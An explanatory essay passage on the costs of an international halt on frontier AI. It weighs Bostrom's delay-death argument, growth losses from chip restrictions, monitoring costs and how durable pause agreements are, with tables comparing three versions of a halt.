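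Existing models would go out of date more slowly than one might expect. The MIRI draft caps further training of an old model at 10²³ FLOP. By the factor-of-six rule used earlier for biology models, that would let a model with 100 billion parameters train on about 170 billion tokens, or roughly a million books. With inspectors' approval, its owner could update it on new laws, drugs and news without making it much more capable. The draft's research restrictions would also add to the direct cost by ruling out most gains from better algorithms.

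A late halt could take away much of what an earlier one would leave in place. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers what would happen if developers had already built catastrophically dangerous AI before governments acted. Inspectors would have to check what finished models were doing as well as how developers trained new ones. They could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or let chips run only approved models. They would also have to bring even small clusters into monitored buildings. A late halt could therefore do more damage, both by restricting AI that people already rely on and by affecting many more computers that have nothing to do with AI.

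### Lives lost to delay

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence, makes the best-known case that delaying it would lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he notes that about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or 1.9 billion over thirty years at a constant rate. If superintelligence could cure aging and most diseases, many of those people would die because of the halt.

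His simplest model compares life expectancies. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years. Suppose launching superintelligence immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone and otherwise provides this medicine. The expected remaining life is then (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the cure for aging. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

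Bostrom also models how long people should wait before launching AI if safety research gradually reduces the danger. In this model, the best delay is usually a few years or less, but it is longer when the initial danger is high and research reduces it fairly slowly. If the danger is extreme and research hardly reduces it, the best choice is never to launch. He suggests moving quickly until AI is about as capable as people, then pausing briefly before full use. He also warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

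In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues propose the opposite order, stopping before anyone trains a dangerous system. They expect the safety problem to be harder than Bostrom's typical cases assume, so someone who shares their estimates could use his model to support a very long wait.

Bostrom's choice to count only people alive today matters just as much. He says that existential risk becomes the central concern once future generations count too, and cites his earlier result that even very long delays can then be worthwhile. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that ordinary people also want happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. The reply accepted that concern for children favors waiting longer, but said that concern for aging parents favors waiting less. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish statistician Haggstrom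 rejects the paper as accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A 97% threshold also describes an average, so a small chance of a 1,400-year life counts as fair compensation for near-certain death. Few people would accept that bet for themselves or impose it on others.

Under the delay argument, halting AI could nonetheless cause far more deaths than the spillover to science and the wider economy. If advanced AI would have prevented just 0.1% of the world's deaths, a halt would mean about 62,000 more deaths a year. The only comparable figure for the spillover is the earlier estimate of about 220 American deaths a year from less accurate temperature forecasts. That estimate covers one country and one kind of harm, so the true total would be larger, and nobody has measured how many deaths slower drug simulations would add.

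### Thirty years of slower growth

Growth rates offer a common scale for the direct cost and the spillover. If a halt lowers annual growth by 0.3 percentage points, each year's output relative to the path without a halt is about 0.997 times the year before. After thirty years the economy is at 0.997³⁰, or 91%, of the size it would have reached. The dollar column assumes that US output, now about $32 trillion a year, would otherwise grow by 2% a year:

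| Growth lower by | Output in year 30 | Yearly US loss by then | AI forecasts near this rate | Chip estimates near this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 3% lower | $1.7 trillion | Acemoglu; Penn Wharton is lower still | Losing a sixth of information technology's recent contribution |
| 0.3 points | 9% lower | $5 trillion | Filippucci and colleagues' low end; OECD's low end is slightly higher | Losing half of that contribution |
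| 1.0 points | 26% lower | $15 trillion | Economists' rapid scenario; high ends of OECD and of Aghion and Bunel | None |

The chip column uses the earlier finding that information technology added about 0.6 points a year to US growth in output per hour between 2004 and 2012. The Forecasting Research Institute cites a similar figure for the late 1990s, when the information technology boom raised growth in total factor productivity by 0.6 points. Slower chip improvement could hardly reduce growth by a full point a year, because that is more than information technology's entire recent contribution. AI could plausibly add a point or more, so its range extends much higher.

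These figures assume that growth stays lower for the full thirty years. After a ten-year halt the gaps would be about 1%, 3% and 10%. The direct cost might also shrink once the halt ended, because developers could build the postponed systems and the economy could catch up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that most proposals plan for an end to the limits because the forgone benefits are so large, but the eight agreements he surveyed, mostly on arms and the environment, don't specify what would end them. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for relaxing the cap. As Bostrom points out, the benefits would come too late for anyone who had died in the meantime.

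### What monitoring would cost

Monitoring would probably cost the least money. If the coalition employed 10,000 inspectors and support staff at $300,000 each, it would spend $3 billion a year. Attaching a $1,000 device to each of the 15.8 million H100-equivalents in the largest AI data centers, and replacing the devices every five years, would add about $3 billion a year. The total would be about 0.02% of US output. Delays from inspections, such as months without a machine or an approval, could easily cost users more than the inspectors do.

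The cost of monitoring matters more for whether the halt lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. Each country keeps to the agreement only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than the country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so each year a secret project could reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. In Gan's numerical example, cooperation can last about 19 months. If both countries also do matched safety research and verify it, it lasts almost 26 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32.

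All of those figures are far short of thirty years, and they come from one illustrative set of numbers. Even so, growth in computing shortens the response time, and a cap on chip production or a freeze on chip research slows that growth. The rules that harm other users most may therefore also be the ones that help a halt to last.

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, reaches a similar result by looking at would-be violators. Once someone has shown that an AI ability is possible, copying it gets cheaper as hardware, algorithms and knowledge improve, so more groups find it worth acquiring and a regime has to hold back more of them.

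### Three versions of a halt

The spillover cost depends mostly on what happens to chips. The table compares three versions, with rough figures for how much smaller the spillover would make the economy after thirty years:

| Version | Spillover after 30 years | Direct cost | Time a violator would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow cap with working exemptions | 0 to 3% | From almost nothing to 26% or more | Short, and shrinking as chips improve |
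| Cap with chip research frozen | 9 to 17% | The same, and existing AI stays dearer to run | Short, but shrinking more slowly |
| Chip industry dismantled | Probably 17% or more | The same, plus the gradual loss of existing AI | A decade or more |

Under a narrow cap, halting AI would cost more than the spillover to science and the wider digital economy on nearly any forecast in which future AI matters at all. Scientists could keep their machines, and chip makers would lose only some of their customers. If phone buyers paid for most progress and yearly chip improvement fell from 20% to 18%, the economy might lose a tenth of the 0.6 percentage points that information technology adds to annual growth. That would leave output about 2% lower after thirty years. Bayesian Investor's model assumes that imperfect rules would slow other high-performance computing by 15%. If that means 15% less computing,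 the statistical link between computing and weather forecasts described earlier implies that errors in forecast temperatures would be only about 0.02 degrees Fahrenheit larger. Early gains from cheaper hardware could cancel such losses for years.

Slowing or freezing chip research could cost about as much growth as the lower forecasts expect from AI. Halving the rate of chip improvement might cost 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, and stopping it entirely might cost up to 0.6, which would leave output about 17% lower after thirty years. The 0.3-point loss is larger than the whole gain Acemoglu forecasts from AI and close to the OECD's lower figure, but it is less than a third of what the surveyed economists expect from rapid AI progress and about a ninth of Sytsma's median.

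Someone who expects AI to add very little to the economy has reason to see the chip freeze as a larger cost than the forgone benefits of AI, but usually has less reason to fear superintelligence and therefore to want a halt. Most supporters of a halt expect AI to become extremely powerful, and on that view the forgone benefits of safe AI would far exceed the damage to other computing. But an economist might think that superintelligence is possible and dangerous, and still expect regulation, old habits and shortages of other inputs to limit its effect on growth. For that economist, freezing chip research could be one of the largest costs of a halt.

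If governments dismantled the chip industry, computers would wear out without replacement, so the economy would lose some of what it already has as well as future growth. As a crude estimate, undoing the gains from information technology between 1995 and 2012, about 18 percentage points in the same American figures, would leave output per hour about 17% lower. The real loss could be much greater, because banks, hospitals and factories have since reorganized themselves around computers and couldn't simply return to the methods of 1995. It could also be smaller if governments closed only the most advanced factories, since older ones could still make chips for cars and medical equipment. The direct cost of halting AI would rise too, because existing AI systems would stop working as their chips failed.

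### Are the spillovers worth bearing?

Supporters of a halt argue that setting a chip limit too low does less harm than setting it too high, because one that is too low hampers only a few people. By the figures on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a person would have to own at least $270,000 worth of H100s to exceed its suggested limit. The argument works well for limits on private clusters but is weaker for a freeze on chip research, which would affect nearly everyone who uses a computer.

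If a halt lowers growth by 0.3 points, the economy loses on average about 4.5% of its output over the thirty years. If a catastrophe at the start would have destroyed all output, the halt would have to remove a risk of about 4.5% to justify that loss on output alone. The threshold rises to about 14% if growth is lower by 1.0 point, and to about 18% with both losses together. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable. On output alone, removing a 10% risk would justify the smallest loss but not the two larger ones. Counting the lives lost in a catastrophe, and the generations who would never be born, lowers these thresholds a great deal, while counting the deaths Bostrom attributes to delay raises them.

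Some costs don't appear in output. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, could leak secrets to inspectors, and would create surveillance powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They reply that the present course carries a worse risk of abuse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That reply is convincing only to those who expect superintelligence soon, and the agreement would create the surveillance powers whether or not they are right.

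Other critics doubt that the controls would work. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, calls American chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template", because China narrowed the gap in AI during three years of tightening restrictions. The comparison is imperfect because the article criticizes American attempts to deny AI to a rival, whereas the MIRI draft would have China enforce the rules alongside the United States. But countries that stayed outside would have the same incentives to evade the controls. If evasion were widespread, the controls would still harm other users while AI advanced anyway, and the halt would add very little safety.

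### Costs that better drafting can cut

Negotiators can't remove the direct cost of a halt without letting someone build the systems it is meant to prevent, although they can reduce it by keeping existing AI running and allowing narrow models. The direct cost also depends on whether the halt's supporters are right about the danger. If superintelligence would have ended in disaster, its cures and extra growth would never have arrived, so giving them up would be no loss. But a laboratory that waits a year for a computer because of the chip limits loses that year either way.

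Harm to science and the wider digital economy isn't part of the halt's aim, so better rules can reduce it, and some improvements would hardly weaken enforcement. Officials could count only chips that share work, which would spare hospitals and gaming cafés. They could also set deadlines for approving medical models and reserve some of each year's chips for science.

Other improvements would make cheating easier. Raising the 16-chip limit would spare many university groups from moving their machines, but it would also let an unmonitored owner finish a banned training run sooner. Exempting any machine that its owner declared to be scientific would let a government hide a training run on one.

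This choice is hardest for chip research, because freezing it would probably cause the largest spillover short of dismantling the industry but would also do the most to slow the growth of computing power. Negotiators could try to allow research on better transistors for phones and laptops while restricting research on AI chip designs and the fast memory they use. Households would then avoid most of their losses, but scientists would still bear much of theirs because their simulations need fast memory. Better transistors would also help anyone who later built AI chips in secret, so inspectors would need more access to the factories and more time to respond.
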